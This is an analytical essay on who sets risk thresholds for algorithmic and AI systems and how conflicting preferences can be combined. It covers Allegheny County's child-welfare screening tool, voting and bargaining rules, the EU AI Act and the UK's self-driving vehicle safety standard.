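Outside medicine, an alert may benefit one person and harm another. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool since August 2016 to help staff decide which reports of child neglect to investigate. The tool predicts the chance that a court will remove a child from the home within two years and converts it into a score from 1 to 20.

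*Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019), from Allegheny County's Department of Human Services, explains how the county chose its original threshold for a "mandatory" investigation, which a supervisor could still overrule. The county wanted to capture as many as possible of the children who had died or nearly died from abuse, because its leaders gave these cases the highest priority. Investigating every report would have captured all of them, but the county settled on a threshold that covered 24% of reports and 49% of those children. In doing so, it implicitly set a limit on how many investigations were acceptable.

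The 49% overstates what the threshold could prevent, because some of the deaths and injuries happened before the report, and only 18 reports came more than 50 days before the incident. Of the reports above the threshold, 22% led to a child's removal within two years. The other 78% count as false alarms only if investigating a family that stays together frightens the family without helping it.

*The Devil is in the Details*, an audit by the American Civil Liberties Union, shows that a technical choice can change who crosses the threshold. For example, if a family has children aged 5, 10 and 15 with scores of 5, 10 and 18 respectively, the tool uses the highest score, 18, even when the report concerns the youngest child. Under the current rule, a score of 18 or more sends the report to investigation by default if any child is under 16. The audit found that this rule labelled 33% of Black households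 and 20% of other households high-risk.

The families had little visible part in these decisions. Allegheny County DHS (2024) describes the rules for using the score as "driven by leadership", with input from frontline staff. In *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, Pandey and Saxena (2026) found that the county's documents named professionals such as caseworkers, service providers and a judge as participants, but no affected families. Parents may have spoken without being recorded, but the missing records make it hard to tell whether their objections changed anything.

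Researchers later held discussion groups that included parents. Participants said the tool widened surveillance of families and that the county should give them the money instead. The county replied that the concerns reported in the study "did not appear justified", citing evidence that the tool had reduced racial gaps. The county could use that evidence to answer a complaint about bias, but not one about how to spend the money.

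### Unequal errors

*Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) compared the county's decisions before and after it introduced the tool. The paper counted a case as missed if the county didn't investigate but removed a child within six months, and an investigation as needless if it confirmed no allegation.

| Errors per 1,000 reports | Before | After |
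|---|---|---|
| Missed cases, white families | 15 | 12 |
| Missed cases, Black families | 30 | 27 |
| Needless investigations, white families | 217 | 178 |
| Needless investigations, Black families | 248 | 202 |

All four rates fell, but both kinds of error remained more common for Black families. Moving the threshold can't fix that disparity, because lowering it would add needless investigations and raising it would miss more cases. Setting a separate threshold for each race could equalize one kind of error, but the county would then treat two families with the same predicted risk differently because of their race.

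Two of the three researchers helped develop the tool, which is a reason for caution. They compared their results with those for more serious reports, which the county must by law investigate whatever the score. Needless investigations became more common among those reports, so a general trend doesn't explain the improvement. But they measured missed cases by the county's own decisions to remove children, so any bias in those decisions will also bias the error rates.

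Other evidence seems to contradict these results, but both could be right. Pandey and Saxena cite a study in which the algorithm alone would have produced a 20% gap between the rates at which the county investigated Black and white children, while staff reduced the gap to 9%. AP (2022) reported from the same research that staff disagreed with the scores about a third of the time. That research compares staff who have the tool with the tool alone, while Rittenhouse and colleagues compare staff who have the tool with staff who don't. The tool may therefore have improved the staff's decisions even if they also corrected some of its mistakes.

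### Alarm fatigue and over-reliance

Net benefit is calculated as if staff act on every alert. In the example of 1,000 patients, 300 of the 380 alerts are false, and staff who keep checking false alarms may start to ignore alerts, a problem known as alarm fatigue. If they dismiss 30% of alerts without looking, they catch about 56 cases instead of 80, and net benefit falls from 0.064 to 0.045. They would catch more cases with a higher threshold that produced only 190 alerts, 70 of them real, if they checked every one. A hospital should therefore measure how staff respond to alerts before it settles on a threshold.

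Staff can also trust a system too much. The 620 patients without an alert in the example include 20 who have the disease, about one in 31, and a doctor who assumes that no alert means no disease will miss them. Displaying the probability as well as the alert would help, because a patient at 4.9% needs more attention than one at 0.1%. Allegheny County, by contrast, shows screeners a "high-risk protocol" label instead of a score for its highest-risk reports.

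A software fault in the tool's first year partly tested whether staff relied on it too much. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) examined decisions that staff made while the tool displayed some wrong scores. According to Allegheny County DHS, those decisions matched the correct scores, which staff hadn't seen, more closely than the wrong ones they saw. Staff also had the call itself and the family's records, which probably helped. In later interviews, however, some screeners said they felt pressure to follow the tool or were reluctant to do the extra work needed to disagree with it.

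### Who should set the threshold

A patient considering a biopsy bears the harm of both a missed cancer and a needless procedure, which is a good case for letting patients choose the threshold with their doctors. Vickers and colleagues note that a younger patient with school-age children may want a biopsy even at a low risk of cancer, while an older patient who dislikes invasive procedures may not. They think it would be unreasonable to demand a risk above 20% before accepting a prostate biopsy. A hospital could set a range, perhaps from 3% to 20%, and let each patient choose a threshold within it. It would need enough appointments for the patients who choose 3%.

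A child-welfare screener doesn't directly bear the harm of a missed case or a needless visit. If each screener chose a threshold, two identical families could get different treatment depending on who answered the phone. Screeners might also set their thresholds low to protect themselves, because the public is more likely to hear about a child's death than about a needless visit. Fear of liability could put similar pressure on doctors.

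For decisions like these, a public body should set one threshold and publish the ratio behind it, such as ten investigations for each child who needs protection. Parents and people who grew up in care could then dispute that ratio without having to understand the model. Staff would still need to be able to overrule an alert when a caller gives them information the model doesn't use. In an early study, Allegheny's supervisors overruled about a quarter of "mandatory" investigations. The county records and reviews these decisions, and the reasons could show whether supervisors had better information or thought the threshold was too low.

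## Combining thresholds that conflict

People who have studied the same evidence together may still want different limits, but a grid controller can follow only one, so their answers have to be combined using an aggregation rule. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the common rules, such as weighting groups by population, requiring consensus or doing the best for whoever is worst off, reflect different priorities. Choosing a rule is therefore another value judgement.

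### A single number

Suppose five panel members each write down the highest yearly chance of a 40-minute power cut they would accept: 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 10%. The mean is 4% and the median is 3%. The member who wants 10% finds both too strict. That member can raise the mean to 10% by writing 40% instead, but the median stays at 3%.

The member who wants 1% can't retaliate in the same way, because no limit can be below zero and writing 0% would lower the mean by only 0.2 points. Averaging therefore favours whoever wants a loose limit. An analyst could average the logarithms instead, since risks often span several powers of ten, but then a single answer of zero would make the result zero.

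Using the median removes the incentive for this kind of exaggeration. The member who wants 10% could move the median only by writing a number below 3%, which would make the limit stricter. This works if preferences are single-peaked, meaning that each person has one favourite limit and likes other limits less the further they are from it in either direction. *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness* (Moulin, 1980) showed that the median has a central place among the rules that give nobody a reason to lie under this condition. The median also beats every other limit in a majority vote, because three of the five members prefer 3% to anything higher and three prefer it to anything lower.

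A panel that wants to be more cautious can still use a median. *Strategy-proofness with single-peaked and single-dipped preferences* (2023) describes a wider family of rules, the generalised medians, that resist lying as well as the ordinary median does. Organisers can build such a rule by adding fixed ballots before anyone votes. With two extra ballots at 0%, the median of all seven is 2%. With four, it is 1%, so the strictest member decides. The organisers can announce the number of extra ballots in advance so that people can argue about how cautious the rule should be.

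Some preferences have a dip instead of a peak. The same paper gives the example of a prison, which people want as far away as possible in either direction. A resident might think driverless taxis should pass a school either very slowly or at the same speed as other traffic, because a speed in between tempts other drivers to overtake. For that resident a middle speed is the worst choice, and using the median no longer prevents people from gaining by lying about their preferences.

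### Averaging whole sets of values

The Moral Machine, an online experiment, asked people whom a driverless car should save in an unavoidable crash, for example young passengers or elderly pedestrians. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017), by Noothigattu and colleagues, used answers from 1.3 million participants to estimate how much weight each person gave to features of the outcome, such as the ages of those involved, and then averaged the weights. A car could use the average weights to score the possible outcomes and choose the best one.

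Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, studied what this does to a minority. In their simplified model the population has two groups, and everyone within a group agrees. Each group's weights form an arrow of the same length, and the angle between the arrows measures how much the groups disagree. The average arrow lies between the two, but closer to the majority's. The minority's share of victories in disputed cases is

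(angle between the average and the majority) ÷ (angle between the two groups).

For a minority of 30%, the formula gives these results.

| Angle between the groups | Share of all cases in dispute | Disputes the minority wins |
|---|---|---|
| 30° | 17% | 29.6% |
| 90° | 50% | 25.8% |
| 150° | 83% | 12.5% |

When people's reported weights are averaged, the minority always wins a smaller share of disputes than its share of the population, even if everyone is honest. It does worst when the groups disagree most. If people exaggerate, the majority can always report weights that cancel out the minority's, so that the average matches what the majority really wants. Feffer and colleagues proved that whenever the two groups' strategies settle into a stable pattern, the majority wins every dispute. The members of a group don't have to conspire, as long as they know the sizes of the groups and the direction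 of the average.

Taking the median of each weight separately removes the reason to lie, but the majority then wins every dispute, even when everyone answers honestly. The same happens when people choose a single number. If 70% of customers want a limit of 10% and the rest want 1%, the median is 10%, and the minority's answers have no effect.

Drawing one person at random and adopting that person's weights would, on average, let the minority decide in proportion to its size, and nobody would gain by lying. Economists have objected that this leaves too much to chance, and that objection seems right for a safety limit. The grid region's 800 ventilator households would have a 0.08% chance of choosing the limit for everyone, and otherwise their answers would have no effect.

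Real groups are less uniform than the ones in this model. Few people have a reason to lie in the Moral Machine, an online survey about imaginary crashes, but a company that could lose money under a strict limit does. The results on exaggeration therefore matter more for setting an actual threshold than for interpreting the survey.

### Options that don't fall on a line

The operator also has to choose how the controller decides whom to cut off, and the options have no natural order. The controller could disconnect whichever line is easiest to switch off, cut off factories first, or rotate the cuts between areas. Three parties might rank these options as follows.

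| | Operator | Hospital | Factory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | Easiest line | Factories first | Rotation |
| Middle | Factories first | Rotation | Easiest line |
| Worst | Rotation | Easiest line | Factories first |

Two of the three parties prefer "easiest line" to "factories first", two prefer "factories first" to "rotation", and two prefer "rotation" to "easiest line". So whichever mode the operator adopts, a majority would prefer a different one.

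In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting procedure fully escapes such problems. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* sets out four conditions for a procedure that combines individual rankings into a consistent collective one:

- It can handle any coherent set of individual rankings.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the collective ranking.
- No single person's preferences always decide the result.
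- The collective order of two options depends only on how people rank those two.

Each condition sounds modest, but no procedure can meet all four when there are at least three options and two people. The organisers have to choose which one to give up. If they use the median, they give up the first condition, because the median works only for single-peaked preferences.

The Borda count violates the last condition. People rank the options, and each option earns a point for every option ranked below it. Suppose three parties rank "easiest line" first, "factories first" second and "rotation" last, while two parties rank "factories first" first, "rotation" second and "easiest line" last. "Factories first" wins by seven points to six. If the operator removes "rotation", which nobody ranked first, "easiest line" wins by three points to two. Whoever chooses the options can therefore change the winner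 by adding or dropping one that has no chance of winning.

### Asking which options are acceptable

A group may only need to decide which options it accepts, rather than rank them or pick a single winner. In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) ask which options society should consent to. The answer can be all of them, some or none. Each participant ranks the options and marks the ones they find acceptable. One of the paper's examples is deciding which actions an autonomous energy grid may take without human approval. The work comes from Markus Brill's ARIA-funded team.

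Dong and colleagues give three reasons to withhold consent from an option: too few people approve of it, it imposes a disproportionate burden on a minority, or a clearly better option exists.

The simplest test of support is a fixed minimum share of approvals, like the 80% that Snohomish County's assembly required. It applies to each option separately and is easy to explain, but it counts mild and severe objections equally. If seven out of ten parties approve of a mode, it passes at 50% and fails at 80%, whether the other three find it slightly inconvenient or think it could kill someone.

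For minority protection, Dong and colleagues adapt a rule that Moulin devised in the early 1980s. Under their Disapproval Veto Core, a group can block an option if it meets two conditions:

- The share of all options that every member of the group prefers to this one is greater than 1 − (size of the group ÷ number of participants).
- No member of the group approves of the option.

A smaller group therefore needs a stronger shared objection to block an option. Suppose ten parties consider five operating modes for the grid: the three above, one that cuts off paid volunteers first, and one that waits for a human operator's approval. Three parties disapprove of "easiest line" and rank it last, so they all prefer the other four modes to it, a share of 0.8. They need a share above 1 − 3/10 = 0.7, so they can block it even though the other seven parties approve. If only two parties object in this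 way, they can't block it, because their share is still 0.8 and they need more than 1 − 2/10 = 0.8.

The objectors also have to agree on which modes are better than "easiest line". If one of the three ranks "rotation" last and "easiest line" fourth, there are only three modes that all of them prefer to "easiest line". Their share falls to 0.6 and the veto fails. That objector could restore the veto by pretending to rank "easiest line" last. Dong and colleagues assume that people answer truthfully and leave false rankings to later research.

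### Giving more weight to weak support

The basic veto rule can accept an option that hardly anyone approves of, if its opponents disagree about what they would prefer. Doubling everyone's veto power would guarantee that every accepted option has majority support, but it would also double the power of the smallest groups. Dong and colleagues prefer a variant, the Approval-Weighted Veto Core, which divides the size of the blocking group by the number of people who approve of the option instead of by the total number of participants. A group that disapproves can block the option if

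(size of the group ÷ number who approve) > 1 − (share of options that all its members prefer).

The table applies both rules to "easiest line", assuming that all the objectors rank it last and everyone else approves.

| Objectors | Basic rule | Approval-weighted rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 0.8 > 0.9 is false: can't block | 1/9 > 0.2 is false: can't block |
| 2 of 10 | 0.8 > 0.8 is false: can't block | 2/8 > 0.2 is true: can block |
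| 3 of 10 | 0.8 > 0.7 is true: can block | 3/7 > 0.2 is true: can block |

The variant also guarantees that at least half of the participants approve of any option that passes. It prevents an odd result of the basic rule, under which adding people who dislike an option can let it pass by making the original objectors a smaller share of the total. But stronger vetoes sometimes leave no acceptable option. For the grid, that would mean keeping the older equipment until someone designs a better mode.

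Both rules count options, so the operator could manipulate them by changing the menu. Suppose it offers two nearly identical versions of "easiest line", for six modes in all. The three objectors all prefer only four of the six modes to the less bad version, a share of 0.67. The basic rule requires more than 0.7, so they can't block that version. They can still block it under the approval-weighted rule, because 3/7 is greater than the remaining share of 0.33, but with three versions they couldn't block the least bad one under either rule. Someone other than the operator should check the menu for near-duplicates before the vote.

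Dong and colleagues compare options in pairs to exclude those that are clearly inferior. Under their rule, if there is at least one mode that everyone approves of, any mode that someone disapproves of is excluded. That makes sense when the group needs only one option. It suits a grid controller less well, because an emergency may rule out the favourite mode, and the controller would then need another that most people can tolerate.

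### What the tests on five datasets found

Dong and colleagues tried the rules on five collections of preferences: people's rankings of AI answers to ethical questions, surveys about political elections, 301 people's priorities for allocating kidneys, Moral Machine results with each of 137 countries treated as one voter, and simulated preferences. The table shows how often majority approval accepted at least one option that a minority could have blocked under the basic veto rule, and how often the veto rule accepted at least one option that fewer than half of the voters approved.

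| Dataset | Cases | Majority approval failed a minority | Basic veto rule accepted an option without majority approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI answers | 319 | 50 | 52 |
| Elections | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Kidney allocation | 60 | 37 | 60 |
| Moral Machine | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Simulated votes | 600 | 115 | 347 |

The approval-weighted rule had neither kind of failure, but the mathematics guarantees this, so how often the simpler rules failed is more useful to know. In the typical election, only 4% of voters approved of the least popular option that the basic veto rule accepted, which hardly amounts to consent.

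Even the approval-weighted rule often accepted options that someone disapproved of when everyone approved of another. Among the AI answers, this happened in 132 of the 175 cases with a unanimously approved answer. Adding the pairwise comparison removed all such cases, but in the kidney dataset it left little more than one option out of 100.

None of the datasets recorded people setting a safety limit for a system that could hurt them. Some of the approvals were also artificial. In the kidney dataset, for example, the researchers generated the patients at random and assumed that a voter approved of any patient with a positive score. The tests are good evidence that the choice of rule matters, but weak evidence about how often a real grid panel would run into each problem.

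### Looking for a mixture everyone accepts

When no single option satisfies everyone, a mixture of options might. *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (Choo, Goldberg and Teh, 2026) gives the example of sending 90% of traffic to a capable but riskier AI model and 10% to a more robust one. Its method uses only yes-or-no questions to find a mixture that every stakeholder accepts, or to prove that none exists.

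The method assumes that each stakeholder gives every option a score from 0 to 1 and accepts a mixture if its average score reaches their personal minimum. If *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃ are the shares of three options and *u*₁, *u*₂ and *u*₃ are a stakeholder's scores for them, the stakeholder accepts when

*x*₁*u*₁ + *x*₂*u*₂ + *x*₃*u*₃ ≥ minimum.

Choo and colleagues give an example with three parties. The last column shows each party's average score for a mixture of 25% option 1, 60% option 2 and 15% option 3.

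| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Minimum | Mixture (0.25, 0.60, 0.15) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party 1 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.64 |
| Party 2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.725 |
| Party 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.32 |

No single option is acceptable to all three parties, but the mixture is. For example, party 1's average is 0.25 × 1.0 + 0.60 × 0.6 + 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.64.

The organisers don't know the scores or minimums in advance. In the simplest version, software proposes a mixture, and each party in turn accepts or refuses it. When one refuses, that party judges each option on its own. The software then offers that party mixtures of one acceptable and one unacceptable option, halving the range each time, until it finds the point where the answer changes from no to yes. A few such points are enough to work out all the mixtures the party would accept. The software then proposes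 a new mixture that fits all the answers so far, and repeats the process until everyone accepts or no mixture fits.

Sometimes no mixture of options can meet every party's demands. If one party insists on at least 60% of option 1 and another on at least 60% of option 2, their demands add up to 120%. The method can identify a small set of parties, no larger than the number of options, whose demands are incompatible. The organisers then know whose objections a new option has to address.

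Real people would find the questions demanding. With five operating modes, learning one party's limits to within a percentage point takes about 33 questions, one for each mode plus four searches of seven questions each. Many would be like "Would you accept 62% of this mode and 38% of that one?" A company's safety team could probably answer consistently, but most households couldn't. Choo and colleagues leave handling inconsistent answers to future work.

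They also do not consider strategic answers, which could change the result. In the example, party 3's real minimum of 0.3 requires at least 12.5% of option 3. If party 3 claims a minimum of 0.35, the share must rise to almost 19%, which the other two can still accept. If it claims 0.4, no mixture works, and the method wrongly rules out agreement.

### Who gets the riskier option

The method treats a mixture as acceptable if its average is good enough. But an average can hide a much higher risk to a few people, as with the ventilator patients whose line the controller always cut first. Suppose one grid mode gives a ventilator patient a one-in-1,000 chance of dying each year, and another gives a one-in-100,000 chance. A mixture with 5% of the riskier mode has an average risk of

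0.05 × 1/1,000 + 0.95 × 1/100,000 ≈ 1/17,000.

That average risk is below HSE's limit for the public. If the controller alternates between the modes so that every patient spends 5% of the year under the riskier one, each patient has this average risk. But if it always uses the riskier mode on the same 5% of lines, the patients on those lines have a risk of one in 1,000. Someone might accept the second arrangement before learning which line they are on, but patients on the riskier lines would have good reason to withdraw consent once they knew.

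People may also object to unequal treatment itself. A household might accept either mode if it applied to everyone, but refuse a mixture that puts some neighbours at greater risk. The mathematical model can't represent this view, because in the model anyone who accepts both modes separately also accepts every mixture of them. In the simplest version of the method, the household would first reject the mixture and then accept each mode on its own. The software would then record the household as accepting everything and send it no more questions.

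Organisers can avoid this mistake by asking everyone whether they accept the final mixture, after describing who would face the riskier mode and for how long. Switching everyone between modes over time is much easier to defend than assigning some people to the riskier mode and others to the safer one.

### Bargaining and the power to walk away

Bargaining theory offers a way to choose between agreements that everyone would accept. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed choosing the one that maximises the product of the parties' gains. A party's gain is how much better off it would be with the agreement than with no agreement.

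Suppose the grid operator and the ventilator households are negotiating a limit. A looser limit is worth more to the operator. If the operator's value is *x*, between 0 and 1, the households' value is 1 − *x*². Both get zero if they fail to agree. The product of their gains is

*x*(1 − *x*²) = *x* − *x*³.

At the maximum the slope is zero, so 1 − 3*x*² = 0 and *x* = 1/√3, or about 0.58. The households get 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67. Maximising the sum of the gains would give the operator 0.50 and the households 0.75, while equalising them would give each about 0.62.

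An advantage of the product is that nobody has to compare one party's units with the other's. If the households scored their gains out of 100 instead of out of one, every product would be 100 times as large, and the same limit would have the largest product. If the gains were added instead, the change in scale would let the households' scores largely determine the choice, because they would be much larger than the operator's.

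The solution depends heavily on what happens if the talks fail. Suppose the operator could then run the controller without the households' consent and get a value of 0.5. The product becomes (*x* − 0.5)(1 − *x*²), which is largest when *x* is about 0.77. If instead the law gave the households free backup batteries, worth 0.5 to them, whenever the talks failed, the solution would shift in the households' favor.

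| Without an agreement | Operator gets | Households get |
|---|---|---|
| Both get 0 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| Operator gets 0.5, households get 0 | 0.77 | 0.41 |
| Operator gets 0, households get 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.83 |

The households need the same protection in all three cases, but the agreed limit changes with how well each side would do without an agreement. Nash bargaining is therefore a reasonable way to divide the benefits when the parties start from a fair position, but it is poorly suited to correcting an unfair one. A government that wants a fairer result could change the starting point, for example by prohibiting the controller until the households agree.

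The search for an acceptable mixture has a similar weakness because, as Choo and colleagues note, stakeholders often judge a proposal against the system already in use. A household that puts up with frequent power cuts may accept a controller that is only slightly better, so its consent would not show that the controller is safe enough.

### Harms that people can't put on one scale

Nash's rule avoids comparing different people's gains, but both it and the search for a mixture require each party to express its own gains as a single number. A patient would have to score the fear of a power cut, the chance of dying and the value of a lower bill on the same scale, which may be impossible if choosing among them is "hard" in the sense Dobbe and colleagues describe.

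The veto rules need only a ranking and a list of acceptable options. These are easier for people to provide, but they must still rank a mode that threatens their health above or below one that threatens their income. A simple approval vote requires the least from people, because they can reject both modes without comparing them, but the organisers learn little about how strongly people object to each mode. When people can't compare the harms, it is probably better to go without this information than to ask for numbers they would have to make up.

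### Rights and very small groups

Proportional vetoes protect minorities of a reasonable size but do almost nothing for very small ones. If each of the region's million customers had an equal vote, the 800 ventilator households would be 0.08% of voters. Even if they all ranked the same mode last, they could block it under the basic rule only if the menu had more than 1,250 modes. In the example with ten parties, three objectors could block a mode because each party counted as a tenth of the total. An organisation that speaks for all 800 households would have the same weight as the grid operator, but only if whoever drew up the list of parties had included it.

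Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* that different groups may deserve different weights at different stages of an AI system's development, and that a democratic process, such as a deliberative council with expert advisers, should set those weights. A council could reasonably give the ventilator households more weight in deciding whose power the controller cuts than in decisions that affect them less, but it would still have to decide how much more.

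Some protections shouldn't depend on weights. A resident should keep the right to refuse to let a care robot film him in the bath, even if his neighbours rank safety above privacy. But even small personal rights can conflict with the seemingly harmless principle that a group should choose what everyone prefers. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter, explains this with an example from the economist Amartya Sen. A prude would like nobody to read a certain book, but would rather read it himself than let his less prudish neighbour read it. The neighbour would most like the prude to read it and, failing that, would like to read it himself. If each decides only about his own reading, the prude leaves the book alone and the neighbour reads it, even though both would have preferred the prude to read it.

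No rule can always respect both personal choices and unanimous preferences. The conflict arises because each man cares about what the other does, and people often care about each other's safety too. For safety limits, it seems better to settle the rights first and then combine preferences only about the options that remain. The grid operator could rule out any mode that gives any individual more than a one-in-10,000 yearly risk of death, however many parties approve of it, and let the panel choose among the others by approval and veto.

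People can also claim a right to avoid having to argue for their interests. The factory might claim a right not to lose its property, and enough such claims would rule out every mode. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* recommends reporting what a boundary rules out, who set it, and whether it silences some groups more than others. The paper is about chatbots, but this advice applies here too. If the cap on individual risk rules out every available mode, the operator has to fit batteries or design a safer mode before the panel has anything to vote on.

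## How laws, standards and developers set thresholds today

Companies and ministers usually set the legal limits on risk from AI systems, and the people affected seldom do. Most laws state these limits in words that companies and ministers have to interpret, rather than as numbers.

| Rules | Who judges the risk | Basis | Whose input the rules require |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The supplier, with an outside check for some products | Residual risk "judged to be acceptable" | Nobody's in particular |
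| UK Automated Vehicles Act | The transport secretary | A careful and competent human driver | Organisations for industry, road users and road safety |
| Developers' own safety frameworks | The developer | Mainly what the model can do | Usually nobody's |

### Acceptable risk in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act sets strict requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those that shortlist job applicants, assess claims for welfare benefits or help run an electricity supply. Article 9 requires the provider, usually the company that develops and sells the system, to look for foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The provider must remove or reduce each risk through design as far as technically feasible, control what it can't remove, and give users the information they need. The residual risk from each hazard, and from the system as a whole, must be "judged to be acceptable".

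The Act initially leaves that judgement to the provider. For most high-risk uses, the provider also checks its own compliance, although many medical devices and some biometric systems need an independent assessment. The provider must test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds set beforehand, but the Act doesn't specify those thresholds. A recital, which explains the law without creating a duty, encourages providers to involve experts and outside stakeholders "when relevant".

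Suppose two companies sell grid controllers in the EU. One accepts a one in 20,000 yearly risk of death for a ventilator patient, and the other accepts one in a million. Each could record its own figure as acceptable. A national authority could challenge the first company, but the Act contains no number for the authority to cite.

Technical standards could narrow the gap. European standards bodies have been drafting a risk management standard for the Act, prEN 18228, and a company that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to meet the requirements that the standard covers. Risk management standards usually prescribe a procedure rather than a limit on risk. ISO 14971, the international standard for medical devices, requires manufacturers to write down their criteria for acceptable risk before they assess a product. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which advises people who write safety standards,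 ties tolerable risk to the current values of society, but a company still has to find out what those values are.

Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that this early planning step determines which impacts a company emphasises, which stakeholders it talks to and what criteria it uses to accept a risk. A provider that never speaks to a household that relies on a ventilator could follow every later step correctly and still apply a limit the household would reject.

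These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists itself, including electricity supply, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices. The delay gives standards bodies time to finish their work, but it also leaves people affected by these systems without the Act's protection for longer.

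### Britain's careful and competent driver

Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the transport secretary must be satisfied that a self-driving vehicle can drive itself safely and legally before it may use public roads. In deciding this, the secretary must have particular regard to a published statement of safety principles. The government must write the statement with the aim that authorised vehicles will be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that roads will be safer than they would be without these vehicles.

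The Law Commissions, the bodies that review the law in England and Wales and in Scotland, had offered the public three possible standards:

- as safe as a competent and careful human driver
- as safe as a human driver who does not cause an accident through their own fault
- safer overall than the average human driver

Everyone who responded to the Law Commissions' consultation wanted self-driving vehicles to be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed about how much safer. The Commissions therefore recommended that the transport secretary set the standard, which treats how safe the vehicles must be as a political choice.

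The government published a draft statement on 17 June 2026 in a consultation paper, *Automated vehicles* (2026). It chose a minimum standard "equivalent to" careful and competent drivers, although the Act would have allowed a higher one. Ten principles describe the behaviour it expects, such as obeying the Highway Code, anticipating hazards, driving predictably and responding to the emergency services.

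A careful and competent driver is safer than the average one, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Suppose, for illustration, that all drivers together injure 100 people in 100 million miles, and that careless or impaired drivers cover a fifth of that distance but cause half the injuries. The other drivers injure 50 people in 80 million miles, or 0.63 per million miles, compared with 1 per million for all drivers. A vehicle that matched them would be 1.6 times as safe as the average driver, well short of the four or five times that people in the Chinese and South Korean surveys seemed to want.

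### Behaviour instead of a number

Some people asked the government for a numerical standard, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. *Automated vehicles* rejects this because British trials are too small to produce statistically significant results soon, collision records are incomplete, and risk varies between types of road. Collision figures also arrive too late to help a minister decide whether to authorise a vehicle.

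A pilot fleet would have to drive 250 million miles without a death to show that it was no deadlier than American drivers. That would take 50 years for 100 taxis that each drove 50,000 miles a year. But the government could have set a numerical threshold for monitoring vehicles after authorisation, when larger fleets will produce more data. It must already publish a yearly report on the vehicles' performance.

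The British government expects vehicles that behave like careful and competent drivers to be as safe as those drivers. That seems plausible for ordinary driving, but an examiner can infer more from a person's good driving test than from a machine's. A person who brakes well for an adult pedestrian will almost certainly brake for a child in a costume, but software might not, and every car running it could make the same mistake. Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, reject human performance as a threshold for military AI partly because machines fail in different and less predictable ways. Their objection applies to some extent to road vehicles too, although the British principles also require a vehicle to recognise its limits.

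### What people disputed

The government asked for evidence in 2025. The Department for Transport's summary, *Automated vehicles* (2026), counts 80 responses, 65 of them from organisations. Safety and road user groups sent 11, insurers nine, and vehicle or technology developers seven. No disability group or local representative group responded, even though wheelchair users and people with guide dogs may be harder for a car's software to recognise. The responses show which arguments exist but are a poor guide to how many people hold each view.

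Critics of the "careful and competent" standard thought it too low for machines that never get tired, and said it implied accepting the current number of road deaths. Supporters thought it realistic, and some industry respondents said nobody had defined a measurable higher standard. Others warned that a stricter rule would delay vehicles that might save lives. A few doubted that the phrase had a clear meaning, since the courts have never set an absolute standard for careless driving.

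The government also wanted a standard that matched a planned United Nations regulation, which uses almost the same phrase. A shared standard makes vehicles cheaper to approve in several countries. It also means that a negotiation between governments has partly settled a question on which the British public was still being consulted.

For the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions on the safety of automated vehicles* (2026), researchers held six deliberative workshops with members of the public in three places. According to *Automated vehicles*, participants moderately supported the "careful and competent" standard, and supported it more once they understood that it was higher than the average driver's. They also found the phrase ambiguous. One participant suggested using the advanced driving test as a benchmark, and others liked the idea. The consultation paper cites separate research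 by the consultancy DG Cities, which found that a standard above "careful and competent" could significantly increase public support.

Of the 59 people and organisations who answered, 85% wanted a principle of equality and fairness. The government replaced this with a principle that self-driving vehicles should improve road safety "for all", avoiding any "disproportionate increase in risk" to one group. The consultation paper's explanation is stricter, saying that overall improvement should not come at the expense of any group's safety. Under the principle's wording, if the vehicles halved passenger deaths but killed slightly more cyclists, a company could argue that the increase was not disproportionate.

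The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, according to *Public invited to have their say on self-driving vehicle safety* (2026). The Chartered Institution of Highways and Transportation, CIHT (2026), wanted more than equivalence and asked for a measurable reduction in deaths and serious injuries and explicit priority for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. The transport technology association ITS UK supported the draft but also called for clear definitions and objective metrics in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026). MPs debated the subject in November, as Salisbury (2026) reported in *IMI calls for mandatory competence in automated vehicle safety rules*. The statement is still a draft, and the British Insurance Brokers' Association, BIBA (2026), expects it to reach Parliament in 2027.

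### Why AI developers use capability thresholds

Companies that build the most capable general-purpose models face a harder problem, because one model can write a letter, find a flaw in a bank's software or explain a dangerous experiment. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to define thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately reduced. Most of the resulting frameworks use capability thresholds. If tests show that a model can do something dangerous, such as giving a novice substantial help with a biological weapon, the company must apply stronger safeguards.

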